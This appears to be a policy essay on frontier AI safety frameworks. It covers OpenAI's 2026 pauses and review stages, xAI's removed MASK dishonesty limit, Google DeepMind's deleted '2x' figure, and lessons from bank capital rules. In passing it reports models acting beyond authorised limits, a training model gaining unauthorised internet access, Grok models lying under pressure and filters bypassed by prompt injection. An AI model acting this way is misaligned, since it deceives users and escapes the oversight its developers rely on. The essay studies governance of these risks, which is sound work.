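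A threshold is of little use if the company misjudges which models are near it, and OpenAI's had given little warning of the July attack. The main model involved was an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), and OpenAI had rated Sol as High. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not running its monitoring on the research model and had underestimated what the model could do.

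The burden on OpenAI was real but is hard to total. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used for monitored inference (running a model to produce output). The increase in its total computing use is smaller, because the total includes other work. If a project used 60 units of computing power for monitored inference and 40 for other work, monitoring would add 12 units, or 12 percent of the original total. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving an amount. It had not announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate how late the model was.

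One part of the automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an older Nvidia graphics chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000. The lost weeks of training probably mattered much more to a company of OpenAI's size, and the July incident accounts for a large share of those weeks.

### Restraint or improvised compliance

One could see OpenAI's actions in August 2026 as proof that a capability threshold can slow a leading company. OpenAI disclosed its doubts within a day, paused work on its most advanced model and kept part of that work paused for weeks, during a commercial race and without a regulator's order. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The written threshold also made it harder for the company to treat Astra as an ordinary upgrade, because anyone could compare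 its announcement with the threshold's definition.

A more sceptical view is that OpenAI decided what compliance meant as it went along. It wrote the standard after building the model, chose which work could continue, judged its own safeguards and released Astra two days after the designation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work, but neither was stopping.

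The favourable view is more convincing about the disclosure, closer monitoring and restricted access that the threshold brought, which probably reduced the risk. The sceptical view is more convincing about the halt. A duty to stop until the company has written its own standard sets almost no minimum for how long the company stops or how good the standard is. The duty would have been much stronger if OpenAI had needed an outside body to approve the standard before resuming, or had published the standard a year earlier.

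It is harder to say whether OpenAI weakened the commitment. If it had a written standard when it first doubted Astra, it did roughly what the text required. Otherwise, it used its discretion to turn a halt into a partial pause.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September stop

OpenAI's next major decision not to release a model came in late September, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after a different kind of safety test, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). During testing, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

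A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test measures what it tends to do. A model that could break into a bank but never tries without permission would do well on an alignment test and still rate as dangerous on a capability test. Astra reached the highest capability threshold in cybersecurity, and OpenAI sold it with safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on alignment, and OpenAI held it back, which was a stricter outcome even though the model had reached no new capability threshold.

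However, the two kinds of test are connected. Once a model is capable enough, the framework requires protection against it being misaligned, and one way to meet that requirement is to show that the model follows instructions. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as capable as Astra, poor alignment results would have weakened the case for releasing it under the existing framework. But OpenAI had not published a minimum score for release, so if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra despite poor results, outsiders could not have shown that the model fell short of one.

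OpenAI's most extensive reported pause also followed an incident. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited, unauthorised internet access. The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞. Its monitoring system had detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. If the 30-minute rule from August applied, they exceeded it by about two hours. The wording "rapidly detect and contain" sets no time limit, so compliance with it can't be checked in this way.

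### From one threshold to several reviews

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November 2026. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its current practice. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It has also built a central control that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order.

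OpenAI now asks for "safety cases", which are written arguments backed by evidence, and wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases. Unlike a single high capability threshold, reviews at every stage can catch a model that behaves badly but is not exceptionally capable. But how strict the reviews are depends on the evidence required, and OpenAI still runs and oversees them itself.

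Outsiders now have a larger role in this process. Two days before publishing the document, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They arrived more than ten weeks after Astra's release, too late to influence the first use of the Critical standard.

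On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds for all leading developers. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage, according to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The first condition would be that developers can monitor their models well enough. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to settle its Critical standard before Astra reached that level and explain in advance how it would monitor a model that had become better at hiding its reasoning.

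## xAI and Google DeepMind: numbers that were published and later removed

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards by words such as "robustly" and "quickly", without figures. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok models, had published a numerical limit in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August. The company's criterion for deploying a system was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure. The limit concerned a model's tendencies, so it was not strictly a capability threshold. Unlike most capability thresholds, though, it included a figure that anyone could compare with a published score.

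xAI dropped the limit in June 2026. Google DeepMind had removed a looser figure from its own framework nine months earlier.

### How MASK separates a lie from a mistake

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes MASK, a 1,000-question test that distinguishes a model's lies from its mistakes, which a test of accuracy cannot do. The tester first records the model's response in a scenario where lying would be advantageous, then uses a separate scenario to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers.

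Suppose a model instructed to promote hotels in Sydney tells a customer that Sydney is Australia's capital. The model lied if it names Canberra when someone asks neutrally, but made a mistake if it still names Sydney.

xAI calculates the rate as follows:

dishonesty rate = questions where the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it / all questions

Evasive answers therefore do not count as lies, and neither do false answers from a model without a stable belief. For example, a hypothetical model that has consistent beliefs on 800 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts half of them would have a lying rate of 40 percent. A model that has consistent beliefs on only 600 and also contradicts half would have a rate of 30 percent. The second model would look more honest, even though it contradicts the same share of its beliefs.

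### Where the limit came from

The 50% figure first appeared in February 2025 as a placeholder in a draft framework from xAI (2025), which read "<X% lying on MASK (e.g. <50%)". xAI made this example the criterion in its August framework without explaining why the limit should be 50% rather than, say, 10%.

xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The model's MASK score, 43 percent, appeared in a document with the same date as the final limit. xAI therefore probably knew that its best model would pass when it adopted the limit. But the number was already in the draft five months before Grok 4 came out, so there is little reason to think that xAI chose it to fit the score.

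xAI later dropped the draft's other example figures, which were suggested limits on six tests of knowledge or skill useful for building weapons or hacking. One was 15 percent on a virology test where expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent and the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4 percent. When xAI tested Grok 4 without safeguards, the model scored 60 percent on that test's text questions and exceeded the draft's figures on the other five tests. These scores would not necessarily have broken the draft limits, which xAI may have meant for models with safeguards on.

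xAI replaced the six limits with a promise that its systems would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This is arguably a better measure because it concerns what users can get from the system rather than the knowledge contained in the model.

xAI also loosened the connection between the numbers and its decisions. In the draft, safeguards were "adequate only if" Grok's benchmark results were within the stated thresholds. In the August version, the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on the results. Both versions allowed for the possibility that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark.

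### Releases above the limit

xAI reported these MASK results while the limit was in force.

| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Below one half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
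| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | 7 April 2026 | Not reported | Unknown |

xAI released both versions that exceeded the limit. Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, came out on 28 August (SiliconANGLE, *Elon Musk's xAI releases agentic coding model aimed at high speed*, 2025), eight days after the date on the framework. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model lied more often than Grok 4 but does not mention the limit. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer any query that did not show clear criminal intent. The company was not seriously concerned, because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant.

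That reason has some merit, but xAI also said it ran the test because people could use the model for general chat. Programmers need honesty too, because a coding agent that hides a failed test can do real damage. xAI could have argued openly that the benefits outweighed the benchmark result, as its framework allowed, and readers would then at least have known that it was making an exception.

xAI could have lowered the dishonesty rate of its next model, Grok 4 Fast, with a single instruction. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports an experiment with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Adding a few sentences about answering truthfully cut the dishonesty rate from 47 to 21 percent with reasoning, and from 63 to 54 percent without it. Grok 4's rate of 43 percent was already measured with an instruction of this kind. xAI's framework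 stated that the company directly instructed its models not to deceive users. According to the card, the prompt deployed with Grok 4 Fast had no explicit instruction against deception, though another passage in the card states that xAI did use this measure. xAI advised developers who needed a truthful model to turn on reasoning and add the instruction themselves.

The experiment also makes the limit harder to interpret, because a MASK score depends on the prompt as well as the model. A business customer who writes a different prompt may get a much less honest system than the one xAI tested.

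Grok 4.1 came closest to the limit without exceeding it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) concludes that honesty training had reduced the model's lying, although both versions lied more often than Grok 4. With 1,000 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for a score of 49 percent runs from about 46 to 52 percent. As in the hypothetical test of 20 tasks, whether Grok 4.1 passes depends on how xAI compares the score with the limit. It passes if only the raw score counts. If xAI had to rule out a true rate of 50 percent, the score could be no higher than 46.9 percent, and the reasoning version would fail. xAI's framework had no rule for how to make this comparison.

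Some of the apparently large improvement from Grok 4's 43 percent to Grok 4.20's 27 percent may well be real, but the two scores may not be comparable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the test as a "modified version" of MASK without explaining the modification, and it does not make clear whether xAI retested Grok 4. xAI gave no score for the mode in which several agents work together, because the test interferes with the agents' instructions. That is a reasonable technical explanation, but without a score, nobody outside xAI could tell whether this mode met the criterion for deployment.

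The limit on biology and chemistry was also ambiguous. The framework did not specify whether the 1-in-20 limit applied to attacks, even though it was meant to stop attackers. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its filter missed 3 percent of direct requests for restricted biology and none for restricted chemistry. When the requests included a prompt injection, which is text added to override the safeguards, the filter missed 20 percent for biology and 12 percent for chemistry. The model may still refuse requests that get past the filter, so these figures do not show how often it answered.

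xAI has not disclosed any release that it delayed or cancelled because of either limit. It may have held models back privately, but the published record contains only releases.

### What a rate just under one half means for a user

MASK uses scenarios that tempt the model to lie, so a rate of 49 percent does not mean that half of a model's everyday answers are lies. The rate is more relevant to a customer asking about a product whose seller has told the model to play down a fault. If each answer under such pressure had an independent 49 percent chance of being a lie, a customer who asked three questions would have an 87 percent chance of hearing at least one lie (1 − 0.51³).

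A low rate of lying on MASK also wouldn't show that a model is safe from the disasters that frameworks are supposed to prevent. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". MASK's scenarios give the model a reason to lie. But a model that secretly pursued its own aims might answer those questions honestly and deceive its developers only when it had something to gain.

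xAI's reason for using the benchmark was that a tendency to deceive may make it more likely that people lose control of a model. This is plausible, since developers rely partly on what their models report. But it does not explain why the limit should be one half. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found that xAI had not connected its numbers to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards. The missing step is the risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues asked for. Without it, the number was exact but arbitrary.

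### The revision of June 2026

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version of December 2025, kept both limits. xAI wrote that version to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, which was about to make frameworks enforceable, so the approach of legal liability did not by itself lead the company to delete its numbers. They disappeared six months later, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

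| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | Below 1 in 2 on MASK | No figure |
| Restricted biology and chemistry | Answers fewer than 1 query in 20 | No figure |
| Benchmarks | Named, with the right to change them | Not named |
| Basis for going ahead | Several factors; benefits may outweigh one benchmark's risks | Risks must be acceptable in xAI's "overall judgment" |
| Decisions covered | Mainly deployment | Development, release and use |

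Some of the new text is stricter. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. It must find the risks acceptable before continuing development as well as before a release, and the text no longer includes the clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark result. Read literally, the new text rules out continuing to develop or releasing a model with unacceptable risks, however useful the model is.

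But xAI decides what risk is acceptable. It refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds without publishing them, so it may still use numbers internally. Releasing a model that lied on 71.9 percent of the MASK questions would have contradicted the December text, but under the June text xAI could judge that risk acceptable. The company first weakened the limit by using its discretion to release models that exceeded it, and then by revising the text.

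xAI published no explanation for this or any earlier revision, according to Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, who traced changes across the industry's frameworks. California's law requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification. Zhu notes that the law does not define the term. Deleting both numerical limits seems material in the ordinary sense of the word, but whether it was so in law is for the state to decide.

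xAI did not abandon the benchmark. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has a section on "MASK-Rectified", and its changelog records that the company corrected the MASK result five days after first publishing the card. xAI therefore gave readers a list of changes to a model card but not to the framework that governs its releases.

### Google DeepMind's example of doubling

Google DeepMind's figure was much less strict from the start. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, one threshold for AI research referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The acceleration had to be substantial, and doubling was only an example. Google could have treated an acceleration of 1.8 times as substantial, or argued that 2.1 times was not, without contradicting the text.

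Version 3.0 (September 2025) changed the wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". As Zhu points out, Google said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. This definition became less exact in two ways, though "sharpened" may be a fair description of the changes to others.

Without the figure, outsiders are less able to predict what Google would count as substantial. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If Google had a similar result under version 2.0, anyone could ask whether 1.9 was close enough to 2, but version 3.0 gives them no figure to compare it with. The change does not necessarily favour Google, which could now decide that an acceleration of 1.5 times is substantial.

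The loss of the baseline may matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI progressed by 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 units in 2025, 2 in 2026 and 2.2 in 2027. Progress in 2027 is then 2.2 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, about 1.8 times as fast as the average from 2020 to 2026, and only 1.1 times as fast as in 2026. All three earlier periods are "historical". If AI gradually speeds up its own development, a baseline that includes recent years hides some of the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to detect. Anthropic avoided this in its February 2026 research threshold by naming a fixed period, 2018 to 2024.

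Google's next revision, version 3.1, was more demanding overall. By Zhu's count, it strengthened 10 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 6, whereas version 3.0 had strengthened 7 and weakened, removed or relocated 17. Google also published an itemised list of the changes in version 3.1, whereas it had described those in version 3.0 only in prose.

### When a company should remove a number

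A poorly chosen number can be worse than none. A customer who learns that a model has passed its honesty limit may not realise that the limit allows it to lie on 49 percent of the test questions. Goodhart's law is also a risk, because adding a few sentences to a prompt can lower the score without changing the model. The phrase "2x" implies a reliable way to measure the speed of AI progress, but researchers disagree about how to measure it. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its sixfold safety buffer.

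Both companies could have made this defence, and it might be correct. The most persuasive evidence would be a company document criticising the number, written before any of its models came near the limit. For xAI, that would mean a document from before August 2025, when Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the MASK limit. For Google, it would help to know how much AI was already accelerating the company's research when it deleted the figure. Convenience would be a likely motive if Google's internal estimate was 1.9 times, but an unlikely one if it was 1.2 times.

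What replaces the number also matters. A company that finds a better test can publish it, set a new limit, and report how its older models score on both tests. The name "MASK-Rectified" suggests that xAI found faults in the original questions, which would be a good reason to stop relying on them, but xAI could then have set a limit for the corrected test. Google could have replaced "2x" with a range, or kept the fixed baseline and dropped only the figure.

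The scores give xAI some support. Grok 4.20 had scored 27 percent in April, so the limit was not blocking that model's release when xAI removed it, although a model still in development might have done worse. In 2025, xAI had also released two versions that scored above the limit without changing the text, so it evidently did not need a revision to release them. In 2026, however, Senate Bill 53 was in effect, and another score like that of Grok Code Fast 1 would have given the state a specific number to cite.

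## Bank capital rules: a numerical limit measured by the firm it binds

xAI could delete its limit on lying because it had written the limit itself. A bank cannot delete the minimum for its capital, which regulators set and the law enforces. But since 2007, many large banks have calculated much of the figure that regulators compare with that minimum. Safety frameworks have existed for only three years, so banking offers a much longer record of what companies do when they control the measurement but not the limit.

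### How the capital ratio works

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have put into the business or left in it. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators want banks to hold more of it against riskier lending, so they compare it with risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one:

capital ratio = capital / sum of (each loan × its risk weight)

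The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors from 27 jurisdictions agree on common rules, sets the basic minimum at 8 percent. Its first standard, issued in 1988, fixed the weights for broad classes of assets. Two loans in the same class required the same capital, so a bank could choose the riskier one and earn more interest without holding more capital.

From 2007, the second standard, Basel II, let banks either keep using weights set by regulators, normally 100 percent for an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating, or calculate weights using their own models. The models estimated how likely each borrower was to default within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a weight. Banks need their supervisor's explicit approval to use their own models, as the Financial Stability Board (2019) notes. APRA, the Australian bank supervisor, gives the usual argument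 for allowing them, that measuring risk more accurately matches capital to it more closely.

Suppose a bank has $8 of capital and $100 of loans. If the loans count at full weight, its ratio is 8/100, or 8 percent, exactly the minimum. If the bank's models put the average weight at one half, its risk-weighted assets fall to $50 and the ratio rises to 8/50, or 16 percent, with no change in the loans or the capital. The bank can now lend another $100 at half weight and still meet the minimum. Losses of 4 percent of its loans would then use up its capital, compared with 8 percent before. Regulators intended this result for loans that are half as risky, but if the estimates are too low, the bank is weaker than its ratio suggests.

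### What German banks predicted and what happened

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared such estimates with actual defaults, using 2008 to 2012 data from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data had applied to use their own models, but these were the largest and accounted for about half the loans.

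Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years these banks had some loans in approved portfolios and some outside them. The banks estimated every borrower's chance of default, but an estimate affected a bank's capital requirement only if the loan was in an approved portfolio.

| Loans of the 45 banks | Predicted defaults within a year | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
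| The bank's estimate affects its capital requirement | 1.8 percent | 2.6 percent |
| The bank's estimate does not affect it | 2.6 percent | 2.2 percent |

On average, then, the banks were too optimistic only where this reduced the capital they had to hold. The recession of 2008 and 2009 doesn't explain this, because it would have made their estimates look too optimistic in both kinds of portfolio, and the gap between the two persisted through the recovery.

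Because the borrowers in the two portfolios might have differed, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where one bank's estimate counted towards its capital requirement and the other's did not. Both banks were estimating the same risk, since a company that defaults on one loan generally defaults on all of them. The estimates that counted were 22 to 29 percent lower. The approved models were better at identifying which borrowers would default, so supervisors had not approved worse models.

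The errors were largest for very safe borrowers, where a lower estimate reduces a bank's required capital the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06 percent would default, and 0.53 percent did. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed 76 percent more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, or about €80 billion instead of €46 billion.

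Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new system, the banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers, a change that a supervisor would have noticed. New loans were the bigger problem. By 2009, banks had underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans granted in the year after the reform than on loans from the year before it.

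Some of this could be innocent, because when several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, each bank ends up with the borrowers it has overrated. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans in approved portfolios, which suggests that they knew about the risk. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the researchers had to infer the interest rates and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

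The problem does not seem to be limited to Germany. *Do European banks manipulate risk weights?* (2018) used the results of a 2014 Europe-wide review of banks and also concluded that banks used their models to lower the weights, mostly for domestic loans and for loans to companies and households.

### Evidence that internal models help

Other research is more favourable. In *Credit risk in European banks*, Cucinelli, Di Battista and colleagues (2018) followed 177 banks in 14 Western European countries from 2008 to 2015. Non-performing loans, on which borrowers have stopped paying as agreed, rose everywhere after the financial crisis, but rose less at banks with approved models. Cucinelli and colleagues suggest that banks had to invest heavily in data, staff and procedures to win approval, and so became better at choosing and monitoring borrowers.

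Well-run banks may also be more likely to seek and get approval for their models. The study corrects for this statistically but does not test whether a bank improved after approval, so some of the difference may have existed beforehand.

The German and European results can both be true, because a bank may choose its borrowers better and still understate how risky they are. Schlam and Woyand (2023) found signs of both. The first portfolios that banks moved to their own models brought the largest reductions in risk-weighted assets, which suggests cherry-picking, but they also found tentative evidence that risk management improved as banks moved more portfolios. A safety framework could have the same mixed effect. Anthropic built better safeguards while preparing for its threshold, and that would be true even if it had interpreted some test results too generously.

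### Three repairs

Basel II required supervisors to approve banks' models from the beginning. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and then check the model against actual defaults every year. Supervisors had examined and approved the models that underestimated defaults.

Supervisors were reviewing hundreds of models one at a time, which made the errors hard to see. A portfolio of 100 very safe loans has about a 94 percent chance of a year without defaults if the true yearly default rate is 0.06 percent, as the banks predicted. If the true rate is 0.53 percent, the chance is still about 59 percent, so a year without defaults is only weak evidence that the banks' prediction was right. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because they examined all the banks' loans together.

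Supervisors have since put more effort into these reviews. The European Central Bank began a programme in 2017 that involved more than 200 on-site examinations. But Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervision would be enough, or that supervisors could solve the problem by supplying the models themselves. They cite Goodhart's law, arguing that banks would adjust their lending to whatever model determined their capital.

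The third Basel standard, written after the financial crisis, therefore relies less on banks' internal models. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, acknowledges in a summary that banks have an incentive to minimise their risk weights and that nobody can reliably model some assets that rarely default. The standard sets minimum values for some of the banks' estimates and bans internal models for certain assets.

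It also introduced a leverage ratio, which divides capital by total exposures and ignores risk weights. The basic minimum is 3 percent, with an additional buffer for the largest banks. A bank cannot improve this ratio by changing its risk estimates. But because a government bond counts as much as a risky loan, a bank subject only to this limit would have a reason to prefer the risky loan, as banks did under the broad classes of 1988.

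The output floor is a compromise between trusting the models and ignoring them. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the regulators' weights would give:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the bank's own figure) and (0.725 × the standardised figure)

In the earlier example, the standardised figure is 100 and the bank's own figure is 50. With the floor, the bank must use 72.5, so its ratio is 11 percent (8/72.5) instead of 16 percent. The table shows how much the bank could lend with 8 of capital under each rule, ignoring extra buffers and differences in what counts as capital.

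| Rule | Maximum lending | Losses that would use up the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' weights of 100 percent | 100 | 8 percent of loans |
| Bank's own weights of 50 percent | 200 | 4 percent |
| Bank's own weights with the output floor | 138 | 5.8 percent |
| Leverage ratio of 3 percent alone | 267 | 3 percent |

The floor would restrain this bank, but the leverage ratio would not, because it becomes the tighter limit only when the average weight falls below 37.5 percent (3 divided by 8). However, the floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank with cautious estimates for mortgages can still use very low ones for companies. The floor's level, 72.5 percent, was also a result of bargaining. The floor was perhaps the most contentious part of the negotiations, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*, and the dispute over its level delayed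 the agreement by a year.

### Delay and weakening up to 2026

The Basel Committee agreed on the floor in December 2017. Banks were to start applying it in January 2022 and reach the full 72.5 percent five years later, according to A&O Shearman's *Basel III finally finalized*. The committee's standards have no legal force in a jurisdiction until it adopts them, and many were late to do so. The Basel Committee (2025) reported in October 2025 that the floor was in effect in around 80 percent of its member jurisdictions, though some were still phasing it in.

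The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and is due to finish in 2030. It also softened the calculation until the end of 2032. When working out the floor, a bank may count a loan to an unrated company at 65 percent instead of 100 if its own model estimates the chance of default at no more than 0.5 percent. The floor exists because such estimates proved too low, so this concession brings back part of the original problem.

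The EU may now keep some of its temporary relief. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compares several reform options and finds that making the transitional relief permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) links the EU's difficulty to the US rejection of the floor.

Under existing US rules, the largest banks calculate their capital requirement with both standard risk weights and their own models, and the stricter result applies. In 2023, regulators proposed a system that would have raised requirements significantly, but it failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026).

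Their second proposal, of March 2026, would go further than the floor by stopping the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk. But it would also reduce the core capital these banks must hold by up to 4.8 percent, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). Banks could still use models for some market risks, such as losses on traded assets, and Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the floor would not apply there. The proposal also set no deadline, which makes it harder for banks' risk teams to get the resources to prepare, according to Bautzer and Wilkes' *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026).

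Regulators can therefore stop letting banks do the measuring themselves and still require less capital from them. The reduction may be justified if the old requirements were too high. But banks had to obtain it through public proposals, consultations and votes, whereas xAI removed its numbers without publishing an explanation.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Banks and AI companies both run measurements that determine their own costs, and both benefit from a low result. The German evidence suggests that such measurements can drift in the company's favour without fraud, even when a supervisor has approved the method. It does not prove that AI companies' tests have drifted, but it means that the companies' good intentions are a weak reason to assume the tests have not.

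The incentives also differ. A bank gains a little from each small reduction in an estimate, while an AI company gains a great deal from a lower score if it takes the model below the threshold, and nothing if the model is far from it. Any bias should therefore be strongest when a model is close to the threshold, which is also when honest experts disagree.

Banks are much easier to check than AI companies. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's risk models, refuse to approve them and demand more capital. AI companies have recently acquired some legal duties to follow their own frameworks, but no supervisor approves their capability tests before the companies rely on them.

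Banks also use a common measure, so two banks that estimate the same company's chance of default should get similar answers, and a large difference is a warning sign. AI companies word their thresholds differently and use their own tests, so two companies can reach different conclusions about similar models without either being wrong.

The lack of loss data for AI is the hardest difference to remove. Behn and colleagues could show that an estimated default rate of 1.8 percent was too low because 2.6 percent of the loans defaulted. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Even in banking, the estimates were least accurate for borrowers that seldom default, and regulators responded by relying less on models for such assets.

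AI companies are easier to check than banks in one respect, because outsiders can test a released model but cannot inspect a bank's loans. But outsiders usually run those tests after release and with the safeguards on, so the tests are a limited check on what the company concluded beforehand.

The banking repairs suggest a way to use a crude measure without relying on it alone. A compute threshold could work like the leverage ratio. Every model trained with more than a given amount of computation would need certain basic safeguards, whatever its test scores. A company could use its own tests to decide whether to add more safeguards, but not to justify fewer. Someone would have to keep the threshold up to date, which in banking is the regulators' job.
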